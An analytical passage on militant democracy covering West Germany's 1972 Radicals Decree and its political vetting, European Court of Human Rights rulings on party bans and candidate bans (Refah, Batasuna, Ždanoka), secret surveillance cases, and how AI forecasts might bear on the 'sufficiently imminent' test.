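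The 2017 test makes this dilemma worse. It rules out a ban while a party is weak, when a ban would disturb few voters, and permits one only once the party is strong and a ban would disturb many. The Nazis would have been safe under the test in 1928, when they won 2.6 per cent of the vote. They broke through in September 1930 with 18.3 per cent, and by July 1932 they had 37.3 per cent and were the largest party in the Reichstag. The second NPD case lasted just over three years. At that speed, an application filed straight after the 1930 election would have produced a judgment in the autumn of 1933, more than half a year after Hitler became chancellor.

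That comparison supports an early examination more than a ban. Wüst's proposal for a working group fits this reasonably well, because it would not commit anyone to applying for a ban. The group could also conclude that excluding the party from public funding would be better, since its voters would keep their representatives and the exclusion would end after six years unless the court renewed it. Waiting also carries a risk, because each state the AfD governs gives it votes in the Bundesrat, one of the three bodies that can apply for a ban.

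The intelligence services that supply the group's evidence will also face the problem of 2003 again. If the Bundesrat decides to apply for a ban, they must withdraw any informants from the AfD's leadership before it announces the decision. They will then know least about the party's inner circle during the years when its leaders have the most reason to hide their plans.

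## West Germany's political vetting of public employees after 1972

West Germany let Communists regroup as the DKP in 1968, and soon had to decide what it could do about members of a party it had chosen not to ban. On 28 January 1972, Chancellor Willy Brandt and the heads of the state governments agreed to bar from public employment anyone who could not guarantee to defend the free democratic basic order at all times. The agreement became known as the Radicals Decree (*Radikalenerlass*).

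The historian Dominik Rigoll points out that the 1972 measure was a resolution restating existing civil-service law, not a decree. Hiring authorities did, however, begin to check every applicant with the domestic intelligence services. No parliament had voted on the resolution, and it had no end date.

*Niemals geht man so ganz* (Kingreen, 2025) traces the resolution to two motives. Conservatives feared a socialist state on the East German model, and student radicals had announced a "march through the institutions". Brandt, who was negotiating with East Germany, wanted to show that his Social Democrats (SPD) were not soft on communism. He reportedly called the resolution a mistake a few years later. He resigned in 1974 after his aide Günter Guillaume turned out to be an East German spy. Guillaume had a record as a loyal Social Democrat, so a search for Communist activity would not have found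 him.

### From query to refusal

The procedure began with the routine query (*Regelanfrage*). The hiring authority sent every applicant's name to the intelligence service, with or without grounds for suspicion, and asked whether it knew of any anti-constitutional activity. The services also passed on information that nobody had asked for.

The service then searched its files, which covered much lawful political activity. The Humanistische Union, a civil-liberties group, published the results of one check on a Professor Narr, whom the chancellor's planning staff wanted for a study group. He had held office in a campaign against emergency laws, had links to the Easter peace marches and had helped edit a student newspaper.

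If the file contained anything, the authority called the applicant to a hearing. Interviewers asked about DKP membership, but also about the main teachers' union, a socialist youth organisation and old student elections. Under the 1972 resolution, belonging to an organisation with anti-constitutional aims raised doubts about an applicant's loyalty that normally justified refusal. The applicant therefore had to dispel these doubts without the state having to prove that he or she posed a danger.

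An applicant who failed to do so did not get the job. Rejected applicants could sue, but appeals often took years, during which they had no post. People already in public service were better protected, at least in Hamburg. The historian Alexandra Jaeger told the local teachers' union, GEW Hamburg (2017), that the union had persuaded the city not to dismiss them before a final court judgment.

Critics called the practice *Berufsverbot*, a ban on working in one's profession. Courts rejected the term because a teacher could still work outside the public service. But the state was nearly the only employer of teachers, postal workers and railway staff, so that option helped them little.

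### How many people it affected

The usual figures for 1972 to 1991, given in the Bundestag research service's *Parlamentarische und zivilgesellschaftliche Initiativen zur Aufarbeitung des sogenannten Radikalenerlasses* (2017), are about 3.5 million people checked, 11,000 proceedings, 1,250 applicants refused and 260 employees dismissed. About 80 per cent of those affected were schoolteachers and 10 per cent taught at universities, while others included nurses, librarians and swimming-pool attendants. The resolution named both right-wing and left-wing extremists, but it affected almost only the left, mainly members and sympathisers of the DKP and smaller Communist groups.

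According to a Deutscher Bundestag paper, these numbers come from two sources. The federal government gave the figures for proceedings, refusals and dismissals (265 in its version) to the International Labour Organization, the UN agency that condemned the practice in 1987. The 3.5 million comes from the political scientist Gerard Braunthal, who published it in 1992 as an upper estimate because the states' statistics were incomplete. Hans Reckers had put the number at about one million in 1979, but some states continued the checks for more than a decade after that.

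Early counts suggest the totals do not fit together well. WSWS (2023), a Trotskyist news site, cites government figures of 450,000 queries between the start of 1973 and mid-1975, with findings in 5,700 cases and 328 refusals. The site is partisan, but Time magazine reported a similar ratio in the decree's fourth year, with 428 of 496,000 applicants barred. At the rate in the WSWS figures, 3.5 million checks would have led to about 2,550 refusals, twice the official number. Either the authorities became more lenient, or they under-reported refusals, or Braunthal's estimate is too high. No count includes people who never applied because they expected to fail.

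### The Constitutional Court's approval in 1975

A regional court president refused one law graduate the practical training that every German lawyer needs, citing left-wing extremist activities. His case reached the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld the vetting practice on 22 May 1975. The judges held that civil servants owe the state a special political loyalty. They had to do more than serve correctly while remaining inwardly distant from the state, and they had to dissociate themselves clearly from groups that attacked the constitutional order.

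The court also allowed employers to count party membership against an applicant even if no court had banned the party. This made the party privilege much weaker in practice. The DKP could put up candidates, but a trainee teacher who stood for it risked their career. An official could reject the teacher on the basis of a file and a hearing, without a ruling from the Constitutional Court.

The judgment's one limit was that the authority could not exclude an applicant for membership alone and had to assess the applicant's conduct as a whole. Jürgen Seifert (1975), in *Auszug aus einer Analyse des Bundesverfassungsgerichtsurteils vom 25. Juli 1975*, objected that the duty of loyalty came from an authoritarian monarchy, and that the judges had never really weighed it against the constitution's guarantee of equal treatment. Kingreen likewise finds little enthusiasm for fundamental rights in the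 decision, and notes that the judges disagreed.

### How the routine checks ended

The SPD and its Liberal partners used that limit to retreat. In October 1975 the Bundestag passed a bill under which membership would no longer decide a case, but the Christian Democratic majority in the Bundesrat blocked it. In May 1976 the federal government gave up the 1972 agreement and adopted its own new principles. That December Helmut Schmidt, Brandt's successor, told parliament that general mistrust led to timidity and fear. Hans-Ulrich Klose, Hamburg's Social Democratic mayor, said in the late 1970s that he would rather hire twenty Communists than unsettle 200,000 young people.

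Bremen was probably the first state to drop the routine query, in 1977. The federal government followed on 1 April 1979, after which it presumed that applicants were loyal and consulted the intelligence service only if it had specific grounds for suspicion and intended to hire the person. It also had to respect proportionality, the legal test that a restriction must serve a legitimate aim, be suitable and necessary, and not do more harm than good.

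Most states governed by Christian Democrats kept the old system or tightened it. Baden-Württemberg stopped in about 1990, and Bavaria was the last to stop, in December 1991. The federal government had taken seven years to retreat, and the country as a whole took almost twenty. Bavaria still replaced the query with a questionnaire about membership of listed organisations. By 1996 more than 160,000 people had received it, and the state had rejected eight because of their answers.

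Party politics did most to end the vetting. The Constitutional Court had approved it and contributed only an argument for narrowing it, and most Social Democratic states had already stopped by the time the International Labour Organization condemned it. The burden of vetting seems to have mattered little, since it fell most heavily on the applicants. The ratchet effect held in some places but not in others. When Christian Democrats took over West Berlin in 1981, they did not bring back the checks their predecessors had abolished, although the city went on vetting police applicants until 1991. Helmut Kohl's federal government also left the 1979 rules largely in place, but never renounced the resolution.

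### *Vogt v. Germany*

Dorothea Vogt taught German and French at a state secondary school in Lower Saxony. She was a tenured civil servant and an active member of the DKP. The state began disciplinary proceedings against her in 1982, suspended her in 1986 and then dismissed her. She returned to her job in 1991, after Lower Saxony abandoned its decree, but continued her case before the European Court of Human Rights.

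In *Vogt v. Germany* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by ten votes to nine that Vogt's dismissal had violated her freedoms of expression and association. The judges accepted that a country with Germany's history could require loyalty from its civil servants, but they objected to how absolute the duty was. According to the summary in *Vogt v Germany*, every civil servant owed it equally, whatever their function or rank, and in private life as well as at work. Nobody had accused Vogt of indoctrinating her pupils, her post carried no security risk, and her party was legal. The state had also let her teach for four years after opening the case, so it is unlikely to have considered her an urgent danger.

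The judgment helped fewer people than its fame suggests. Law and Pluralism's *Vogt v. Germany* explains that the European Convention on Human Rights contains no right to enter the civil service, so a refused applicant cannot challenge the refusal itself under it. In the official figures, refused applicants outnumbered dismissed employees by almost five to one. The federal government called the ruling a decision on a single case with no general consequences. Lower Saxony reached a settlement with Vogt, recorded in the European Court of Human Rights' *Vogt v. Germany* (1996), and paid her substantial compensation. A man named Brenner, whom Baden-Württemberg had kept out of teaching, filed new complaints after the judgment. The school authority told him he was too old to start, according to Tes, a British education magazine.

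### Apologies and a revival in Hamburg

The Bundestag rejected a motion in 2012 to apologise to those affected and compensate them. The states have gone a little further. In 2000 Baden-Württemberg's parliament asked the state government to take back people who applied again, after examining each case. The state's premier, Winfried Kretschmann, refused full rehabilitation in 2012, partly because the files needed to examine individual cases no longer existed. Authorities had destroyed most of the records under data-protection and retention rules, which prevented their further use but also removed evidence people needed to show that the state had wronged them. Kretschmann publicly expressed regret in 2023.

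Lower Saxony went furthest in addressing the vetting afterwards. In 2016 its parliament voted to appoint a commissioner for the people affected, Jutta Rübke. Her office published their history in 2018 as *Berufsverbote in Niedersachsen 1972–1990*.

Hamburg has since brought back the routine query. Its parliament approved the checks by 85 votes to 25 on 17 June 2026, with support from the SPD, the Greens and the Christian Democrats, according to Radio Hamburg's *Hamburg prüft künftig Verfassungstreue bei Bewerbern*. The intelligence service must tell the hiring office what it knows about an applicant, not just that it has information. Hamburg may also consider other states' information about AfD members suspected of extremism, ntv's *Regelabfrage kann AfD-Mitglieder aus anderen Ländern treffen* (2026) reported before the checks started in August.

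Kutter (2026) reports in *Regelanfrage beim Verfassungsschutz* that Hamburg checked more than 4,000 people in the first month and got five hits, including an Islamist and a left-wing extremist. By December, the University of Hamburg had abruptly stopped a researcher from working because the domestic intelligence service considered him part of the left-wing scene. In *Berufsverbote im öffentlichen Dienst*, Schipkowski (2026) sees the case as a sign that the checks are affecting the left after all. The campaign group Netzwerk Berufsverbote argues more broadly in its *Open Letter Against Berufsverbote in Germany* that trade unionists and climate activists can come under scrutiny as easily as members of extremist organisations.

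Kingreen argues that the 1975 ruling has only limited value as a precedent for revived checks such as Hamburg's, because later case law, including *Vogt*, has overtaken parts of it.

### What a more accurate check would change

Screening on this scale can flag mostly harmless people even with a very accurate tool. Suppose, for illustration, that a state screens 3.5 million people, that 1 in 1,000 is a real threat, and that the tool is right 99 per cent of the time for both threats and harmless people. The tool would find 3,465 of the 3,500 threats, but it would also wrongly flag 1 per cent of the other 3,496,500 people, or 34,965. Only about 9 per cent of the roughly 38,400 people flagged would be real threats, because harmless people outnumber threats by 999 to 1.

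| Tool is right | Real threats flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of flagged people who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 3,465 | 34,965 | 9% |
| 99.9% of the time | about 3,500 | about 3,500 | 50% |
| 99.99% of the time | about 3,500 | about 350 | 91% |

A cheaper check makes this worse, because the state no longer has a reason to limit it to job applicants. If it screened 50 million adults, of whom 1 in 10,000 was a threat, the 99 per cent tool would flag about 505,000 people, and only 1 per cent of them would be threats. The state could also afford to repeat the check every year. If the tool's errors were independent from year to year, nearly one harmless person in ten would be flagged at least once in a decade, and if they were not, the same people would be flagged every year.

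The cost of hearings does not fall as fast as the cost of screening. In the early West German figures, the service found something on 1.3 per cent of applicants, close to the 1.1 per cent that the imaginary tool flags. About 94 per cent of those findings did not lead to refusal, so human review mattered a great deal. An authority with tens of thousands of flags and few interviewers would be tempted to shorten that review or treat the flag as the decision.

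Hamburg's five hits are far fewer than the roughly 44 that the imaginary tool would produce among 4,000 people. But the city is looking names up in existing files, so it can flag only people the service has already noticed. A hit shows only that a file exists, which doesn't prove that its subject is dangerous.

Greater accuracy would spare many people a false accusation, as the table shows, but it would not settle what counts as a threat. A perfect detector of DKP members would have correctly flagged Vogt, yet the Strasbourg court found that dismissing her was wrong. The tool would also be hard to test, because rejected applicants never get the chance to serve loyally. The Humanistische Union calls it a fiction that an empty file can guarantee someone's future loyalty, and a better search of the file would not change that.

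The fear that worried Schmidt would remain too, and might grow if people knew the check rarely missed anything. A better tool would also be more useful to whoever governed next. Saxony-Anhalt's intelligence service is part of the state's interior ministry, and the AfD has led the state government since December 2026.

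## The European Court of Human Rights on banning parties

Dorothea Vogt belonged to a legal party, but the European Court of Human Rights has also had to decide when a state may ban a party. A party that loses before Germany's Constitutional Court can complain to the court in Strasbourg, so a ban on the AfD would very probably end up there. The Strasbourg judges cannot restore a dissolved party, but they can rule that a state has broken the European Convention on Human Rights, and the state must comply with the ruling.

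### Two routes through the Convention

In 1949 and 1950, the Convention's drafters shared the worry behind Article 21 of the Basic Law. They feared that people would claim democratic rights in order to end them, as the judges recalled in *Ždanoka v. Latvia* (2006). They responded with Article 17, under which nothing in the Convention gives a state, group or person a right to do anything "aimed at the destruction of any of the rights and freedoms" it contains.

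Article 11 protects freedom of association. A state may restrict that freedom only if the restriction is prescribed by law, serves certain aims such as national security, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The court takes "necessary" to mean that the restriction meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to its aim.

It matters a great deal whether the judges consider Article 11 or Article 17 first. Under Article 11, the state has to justify the ban, but if the judges start with Article 17 and find that it applies, the party has no right to invoke and they never ask whether the ban was necessary.

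The German Communist Party (KPD) complained to the European Commission of Human Rights after Germany's Constitutional Court banned it in 1956. The commission, which at the time decided which cases could go ahead, rejected the complaint under Article 17 in July 1957. It found that the party, by its own declarations, envisaged a dictatorship of the proletariat, under which Convention rights would disappear. It did not consider whether so small a party was dangerous or whether a milder measure would have been enough, although even the German court had required more than a hostile aim.

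### How the court moved to Article 11

The United Communist Party of Turkey registered on 4 June 1990. Ten days later the chief prosecutor applied to have it dissolved, and the Turkish Constitutional Court granted the application in July 1991. The judges accepted that the party did not want one class to dominate the others and that it satisfied the requirements of democracy, but they dissolved it because the word "communist" in its name was illegal and because its programme referred to a Kurdish nation as well as a Turkish one.

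In *United Communist Party of Turkey and Others v. Turkey* (1998), Turkey argued that Article 11 did not cover political parties. Alternatively, it asked the court to apply Article 17, relying on the 1957 decision. A Grand Chamber, the court's largest panel, unanimously rejected both arguments. The judges reasoned that parties are essential to democracy, so Article 11 protects them from foundation to dissolution. They would therefore examine any ban under Article 11 first, and only then decide whether Article 17 applied.

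This order of analysis changed the law. The court still uses Article 17, for example against Holocaust denial, but a government can no longer end a case about a party by pointing to the party's ideology. It needs "convincing and compelling reasons", and it has only a narrow margin of appreciation, the court's term for the discretion it leaves to states.

Turkey had no such reasons. The party's programme called for a peaceful solution to the Kurdish question, and the prosecutor acted before the party could do anything that might contradict that programme. The judges concluded that Turkey had punished the party purely for what it said. They also distinguished the party from the KPD, without suggesting that the commission had decided the 1957 case wrongly.

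The ruling came six and a half years after the dissolution. The party had asked for 20 million French francs for its losses and received nothing for them, and the court told its two leaders that the finding in their favour was compensation enough. Turkey went on losing such cases. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe, the organisation to which the court belongs, supervises how states carry out the court's rulings. Its *United Communist Party of Turkey and seven other cases against Turkey* (2007) covered eight judgments, all about parties that Turkey had dissolved between 1991 and 1997.

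### The ban on Refah

The Welfare Party, or Refah, was a much more serious opponent. This Islamist party, founded in 1983, won about 22 per cent of the vote in Turkey's general election of December 1995, more than any other party. In June 1996 its leader, Necmettin Erbakan, became prime minister in a coalition with a centre-right party. The chief prosecutor applied to dissolve Refah in May 1997, while it was still in government, and Erbakan resigned the next month under pressure from the army.

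Turkish law treated a party as a centre of unconstitutional activity only if courts had convicted its members. On 9 January 1998 the Constitutional Court struck that condition down, and a week later it dissolved Refah for working against secularism. It barred Erbakan and several colleagues from leading or joining any party for five years and removed them from parliament, but most of Refah's deputies kept their seats.

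In July 2001 a seven-judge chamber of the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by four votes to three. The Grand Chamber agreed unanimously in *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003), and set out the test that the court has used since. To decide whether a ban meets a pressing social need, the judges examine three points:

1. Imminence: whether there is plausible evidence that the risk to democracy is "sufficiently imminent".
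2. Attribution: whether the acts and speeches of leaders and members can be attributed to the party as a whole.
3. Incompatibility: whether those acts and speeches together give a clear picture of a model of society, advocated by the party, that is incompatible with democracy.

They also consider the country's history, and a ban that passes on all three points must still be proportionate.

As evidence that the danger was imminent, the judges pointed to Refah's rising vote, which had reached about 35 per cent in the local elections of November 1996. They also cited a January 1997 opinion poll that put Refah at 38 per cent and forecast that it might win 67 per cent at the general election due in roughly four years. The judges admitted that polls can be unreliable, but concluded that Refah had a real chance of governing without a coalition partner to restrain it.

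The Court held that a chairman speaks for his party unless he says otherwise, and it treated the two vice-chairmen the same way. It also attributed speeches by ordinary deputies and a mayor to Refah, because the party had nominated them for office and had not disciplined them. One deputy had predicted that the party's Western-minded opponents would die at the people's hands, and local branches showed members a video of the speech. Refah expelled three of the deputies only after the prosecutor went to court.

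The judges then looked at what these speeches proposed. Erbakan had said that citizens should be able to choose their own legal system, which the judges took to mean that people's rights would depend on their religion. Several deputies had called for sharia, which the court declared incompatible with democracy. Some speakers had also left open the use of force. Judge Anatoly Kovler, who voted with the majority, regretted that these parts of the judgment lacked nuance and thought the court had dismissed legal pluralism too quickly.

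#### Why a state need not wait

Refah argued that in a year in government it had done nothing to introduce sharia or separate legal systems. The court replied that Refah had little chance of doing so while it shared power with a centre-right party. It held that a state need not wait until a party has taken power and begun to carry out its plans, provided that national courts have established the danger after detailed scrutiny and the Strasbourg court can review their decisions.

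The judges reasoned that totalitarian movements had prospered through democratic elections and then abolished democracy. They also reasoned that states have a duty to protect the Convention rights of everyone in their territory, including against private groups, and that a party that takes over the government could violate all of those rights. The argument is hard to answer in principle, since a party that controls the police and appoints the judges can no longer be banned, but it makes every ban depend on a forecast of what the party would do in power.

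### Whether the evidence was good enough

The three dissenting judges of 2001 thought there was very little evidence for the forecast. Refah said, without dispute, that it was the fifteenth party the Turkish Constitutional Court had dissolved in recent times. It claimed 4.3 million members, and its programme expressly accepted secularism. The case against it consisted of about a dozen acts and remarks over about six years, some from long before it entered government.

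Several of these looked trivial when the dissenters examined them one at a time. Erbakan had given a dinner for religious figures. His justice minister had briefly visited a jailed mayor. The cabinet had adjusted office hours for Ramadan, but governments had done so since 1981 and ministers from the other party had agreed to it. Nobody had prosecuted Erbakan or his two deputies for any of the statements. The dissenters accepted that some of the other speeches were inflammatory, but thought the state should have dealt with the speakers individually.

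The majority answered two of these points fairly. A party that means to abolish democracy has good reason to leave this out of its programme, so judges have to look at what its leaders say elsewhere. Prosecution was also not a realistic alternative for much of the period, because Turkey had repealed the relevant offence in 1991. Refah's choice of candidates and its use of the video are reasonable evidence that the party at least tolerated these views.

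The dissenters had the stronger argument about imminence. A party's rising vote shows that it may soon be able to act, but not what it will do. The court inferred that from speeches it described as ambiguous, and it treated a year of ordinary coalition government as uninformative. Kovler found it "rather strange" to see opinion polls in a legal judgment. Two other judges in the majority, Georg Ress and Christos Rozakis, wrote separately to warn that not every breach of the law or of democratic rules could justify dissolving a party.

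#### The Venice Commission's stricter standard

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, adopted guidelines on party bans in December 1999. They would allow a ban only on a party that advocates or uses violence to overthrow the democratic constitutional order. Calling for peaceful constitutional change is not grounds for a ban. Before seeking a ban, a state should consider whether less radical measures would remove the danger. It should not hold a party responsible for what members do without the party's authorisation.

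Refah would probably have survived this standard. The chamber recorded both sides' agreement that the party had so far pursued its aims by legitimate means, so only its ambiguous remarks about force could have justified a ban. The guidelines are not binding, however, and they have their own gap, because a party that openly promised to cancel all future elections but never mentioned violence could not be banned before it won an election.

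#### What happened in Turkey

Refah's members regrouped in the Virtue Party, which won about 15 per cent of the vote in 1999. After the Constitutional Court banned that party in 2001, some of them founded the Justice and Development Party (AKP) under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who had been Refah's mayor of Istanbul. The AKP won 34 per cent of the vote and almost two-thirds of the seats in November 2002. When the Grand Chamber upheld the ban on Refah in February 2003, former Refah politicians had been governing Turkey without a coalition partner for three months.

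In 2008 the chief prosecutor tried to ban the AKP as well. Six of the Constitutional Court's eleven judges voted for the ban, one fewer than the law required, and the court cut the party's state funding instead. The Venice Commission advised in 2009 that Turkey's threshold for bans was too low. An amendment to make bans harder failed in parliament in 2010 by three votes. After a coup attempt in 2016, Erdoğan's government jailed tens of thousands of people and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, and a referendum the next year gave the president sweeping powers. In 2021 a prosecutor applied to ban the HDP, a pro-Kurdish party and the third largest in parliament.

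Defenders of the Refah judgment can say that the danger turned out to be real, but it differed from the one the judges described. Erdoğan weakened the courts and the press and concentrated power in the presidency, as several secular leaders elsewhere have done. He did not introduce sharia or separate legal systems. The critics' case is also incomplete, since the bans may have taught the AKP's founders to moderate their programme, at least for some years. Still, the ban failed as protection. It removed Erbakan from politics and left his voters to a more capable successor, whose government inherited an easy procedure for banning parties.

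### Silence about terrorism in *Herri Batasuna*

Spain's case against the Basque separatist party Batasuna depended much less on forecasting. ETA, an armed group that wanted an independent Basque state, had killed more than 800 people since the 1960s. A law of June 2002 allowed the Spanish Supreme Court to dissolve parties that supported terrorism, and in March 2003 the court dissolved Batasuna and its predecessor, Herri Batasuna. It found that ETA had used both parties to carry out its strategy. Their politicians had shouted slogans for ETA, honoured its prisoners and refused to condemn its attacks.

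In *Herri Batasuna and Batasuna v. Spain* (2009), a Strasbourg chamber unanimously upheld the dissolution of both parties. It repeated that a party may seek even fundamental constitutional change if both its methods and the change itself are lawful and democratic. The parties could therefore seek independence for the Basque Country, but not by supporting ETA. They complained that Spain had punished them for saying nothing. The judges answered that a politician's silence can amount to taking a position, and that the Spanish courts had plenty of other evidence.

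The reasoning about silence is a little worrying, since a government could demand that its opponents condemn all sorts of things. In this case, though, the silence followed killings by a group that the courts had tied to the party. Those killings also made the danger imminent in the ordinary sense of the word, which brings this ban much closer to the Venice Commission's standard than the ban on Refah was.

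Another advantage of basing the ban on conduct was that it gave Batasuna's supporters a way back into politics. Some of them founded a new party, Sortu, whose statutes rejected ETA's violence. The Supreme Court refused to register it in 2011, but the Constitutional Court overruled that decision in 2012, after ETA had given up its armed campaign. This is close to the return to full participation that Kirshner asks for.

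### Ždanoka and the Russian threat

Tatjana Ždanoka's two cases concern a ban on a candidate rather than a party, but they bear most directly on defence against an authoritarian rival. She held a post in the Communist Party of Latvia when it backed an attempted coup in January 1991 to keep Latvia in the Soviet Union. The coup failed, and five civilians died in the fighting. A 1995 law barred anyone who had been active in the party after the coup attempt from standing for parliament, and the authorities kept her off the ballot in 1998 and 2002.

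A chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Ždanoka by five votes to two in June 2004, but the Grand Chamber reversed this by thirteen to four in March 2006. It applied a looser test than the one for party bans, because her complaint concerned the right to free elections in Article 3 of Protocol No. 1, not freedom of association. Under that article, the state does not have to show a pressing social need. For bans on candidates, the judges mainly check that the procedure was not arbitrary.

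The judges held that such a ban would hardly be acceptable in an old democracy, but they accepted it in Latvia because the country had only recently escaped Soviet rule. They said that Ždanoka's present conduct did not matter and that, because she had never distanced herself from the party, the authorities could resolve doubts against her. But they also told Latvia to keep the law under constant review, "with a view to bringing it to an early end". They pointed to the country's growing stability and warned that they might decide differently if parliament did nothing.

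Latvia's parliament rejected repeal three times between 2007 and 2010 and then stopped considering it. In June 2018 the Latvian Constitutional Court upheld the law but narrowed it to people who had endangered the country's independence or democracy and still did. Two months later the electoral commission struck Ždanoka off the list again. In March 2014 she had spoken at a rally supporting Russia's actions in Crimea and had gone to Crimea as an observer of the referendum on joining Russia. She had no criminal convictions, and voters had repeatedly elected her to the European Parliament since 2004.

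She lost again, this time unanimously, in *Ždanoka v. Latvia (No. 2)* (2024). The judges said that parliament's inaction might have counted against Latvia in other circumstances, but the stability of 2006 no longer existed. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, seized Crimea in 2014 and attacked the whole of Ukraine in 2022. The judges counted the 2022 invasion as part of the trend, although it came more than three years after the decision they were reviewing. They concluded that Latvia therefore deserved "an even wider margin of appreciation".

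The judges admitted that the electoral commission's reasons, which drew on reports from the security services, were somewhat vague about what Ždanoka had done to endanger the country. They accepted those reasons because her support for Russia over Crimea was public knowledge. She had also been able to appeal, and her lawyer had seen a previously secret report.

The Latvian court's narrowing of the law was an improvement, since it made the ban depend on what people do now. Strasbourg Observers, a blog on the European Court's case law, describes the Latvian court's review as thorough. Even so, the 2024 ruling is the most troubling of these judgments for anyone who wants a limit on militant democracy. In 2006 the European Court came close to imposing a sunset clause, but in 2024 it gave Latvia wider discretion to restrict Ždanoka because Russia had become more aggressive, even though she controlled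 none of Russia's actions.

The ruling does not seem to be isolated. Verfassungsblog (2025) places a later Strasbourg decision on Latvia in the same line and quotes the legal scholar J. Pleps, who compares direct use of the principle of self-defending democracy to a nuclear weapon, meant for deterrence rather than regular use. Latvia has applied its candidacy ban to Ždanoka for more than twenty-five years. These decisions leave the *Refah* test for party bans formally unchanged, but a government that pointed to Russian interference to justify dissolving a party would probably cite them.

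### "Sufficiently imminent" when a machine makes the forecast

None of these judgments concerns a prediction by AI, so applying the *Refah* test to such a prediction goes beyond what the court has held.

Suppose a government asks its constitutional court to ban a party and submits a model's estimate of a 70 per cent chance that the party will win a majority within four years and then dismantle the courts. That number combines a forecast about votes with a forecast about what the party would do in power. The Grand Chamber accepted the first kind of evidence in *Refah*, where it had a poll and a series of election results. A good model might well predict votes better than the poll.

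The forecast about what the party would do in power is much harder to support. Few parties have won a free election and then abolished democracy, so a model would have few cases to train on, and those come from very different countries and decades. A ban also prevents anyone from checking the forecast afterwards and learning whether the ban was needed. Refah's heirs have never come near 67 per cent in a general election, but that does not prove the poll wrong, because the state dissolved the party before an election could test it.

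The other two parts of the test, attribution and incompatibility, are a better safeguard because both require acts and speeches by identifiable people. A model's inference that a party's leaders secretly oppose democracy is neither an act nor a speech, so it should fail the test however accurate the model is. The party must also be able to contest the evidence, which is far easier when the evidence is a quotation than when it is a model's score.

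AI could also weaken this safeguard by finding quotations to use against a party. In *Refah* the judges weighed together remarks made over several years, and attributed those of elected politicians to the party unless it had distanced itself from them. Software can now search everything a party's members have ever posted. If only one in 10,000 of Refah's claimed 4.3 million members had written something violent, a search would produce 430 examples. No party could disown them all in time, and together they would look like a pattern. A court could guard against this by requiring statements by leaders and elected representatives, as the *Refah* judges did in practice, and by asking how many harmless statements the search had left out.

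A government could more easily use a model's prediction to disqualify a candidate than to ban a party. The test for disqualifying a candidate is looser, and the authorities can resolve doubts against the person. In 2024 the judges accepted vague reasons based on security-service reports, but the politician in that case had well-known views on Crimea. If a model's score replaced that public record, the candidate would have nothing specific to rebut.

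## The European Court of Human Rights on secret surveillance

Tatjana Ždanoka could go to court because she knew that Latvia had struck her off the ballot, but people whose phones a security service taps usually don't know about it. The European Court of Human Rights has spent almost fifty years working out who may complain about secret surveillance and what should protect everyone else. It relies mainly on Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life and correspondence. A state may interfere with either only if the interference is in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as national security.

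### *Klass* and the G10 Commission

In 1968 West Germany passed an act on intercepting mail and telephone calls. Lawyers call it the G10 because it restricts the right to private communication in Article 10 of the Basic Law. Five lawyers, including a judge and a senior public prosecutor, challenged it. They accepted that a democracy needs such powers to defend itself, but objected that the state did not always have to tell people afterwards that they had been under surveillance, and that nobody could contest an order in court.

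The government replied that the five had no case because no agency had ever watched them, and the Convention lets individuals complain only if they are victims of a violation. In *Case of Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights rejected this argument because, if people had to prove that someone had watched them, a state could put its surveillance beyond challenge by keeping it secret. The judges added that the threat of surveillance itself interfered with the rights of everyone who used the post or the telephone. The five could therefore complain about the mere existence of the law. The ruling lets people challenge the rules of a secret system, but it does not help them find out what an agency has done to them.

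The five applicants lost their challenge to the law itself. The judges wrote that secret surveillance of citizens is characteristic of a police state, and that it is tolerable under the Convention only where strictly necessary to safeguard democratic institutions. They warned of the danger of "undermining or even destroying democracy on the ground of defending it". But they also thought espionage and terrorism had made some secret surveillance powers necessary, and they found the German controls adequate.

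Under those controls, the head of an intelligence service had to apply to a minister in writing for a surveillance order. The service needed factual indications that a particular person was planning or had committed a listed serious offence, and had to show that other methods were hopeless or much harder. An order covered only the suspect and presumed contacts, and it lapsed after three months unless the service applied again. An official qualified to be a judge read the material first and destroyed anything irrelevant.

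Two bodies took the place of the courts. A board of five members of parliament, including opposition members, received a report from the minister at least every six months. The board appointed the G10 Commission, which had three members, including a chair qualified to be a judge. The minister reported to the commission every month and, except in urgent cases, asked for its consent before surveillance began. If the commission found a measure illegal or unnecessary, the minister had to stop it at once. The commission could also order the minister to inform the person who had been watched, once this no longer endangered the purpose of the surveillance. Germany's Constitutional Court had required such notification in 1970.

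The Strasbourg judges said they would in principle prefer a judge to supervise the surveillance, but they considered the commission independent and powerful enough. I think they were right about the design, which required a named suspect, a listed offence and a short time limit. The design offers less protection against a hostile successor government, because the board appoints the commission for a single parliamentary term, and a party with a large majority could fill it with allies soon after an election. The judges also assumed, having seen no evidence to the contrary, that officials in a democracy like West Germany were applying the act properly, but such evidence is hard to find when surveillance is secret.

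### From named suspects to search terms

The provisions in *Klass* did not allow exploratory surveillance, but another part of the same act let the foreign intelligence service search international telephone traffic for catchwords, originally to warn of an armed attack. In 1994 the German parliament added terrorism, arms and drug trafficking, money laundering and counterfeiting to the permitted purposes. This was function creep, although parliament did it openly and by statute.

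A journalist and a man who took messages for her in Uruguay complained about the wider powers, but in *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006) the court dismissed their complaint as manifestly ill-founded. The decision is known mainly for its list of six minimum safeguards. The law must state which offences can justify interception, whose communications the authorities may intercept and for how long. It must also regulate how the authorities examine and store the material, what precautions they take when sharing it, and when they must destroy it.

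The court had developed this list in cases about tapping the phones of criminal suspects. Its first two items fit badly with a search of everyone's traffic, which starts without an offence or a suspect. The judges did not address this difference for fifteen years.

The Court did become stricter about requiring grounds for suspicion. Roman Zakharov, the editor-in-chief of a St Petersburg publishing house, complained that Russian law made mobile operators install equipment that let the security services listen to calls. Business Recorder reported that Russian courts had dismissed his case. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), a unanimous Grand Chamber ruled in his favour. Russian law required a judge to authorise each interception, a safeguard the G10 lacked. But officers could use the equipment without showing the operator an authorisation, and the judges saw too little evidence to assess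 whether the interceptions were justified. Some orders covered every phone in the area where a crime had taken place.

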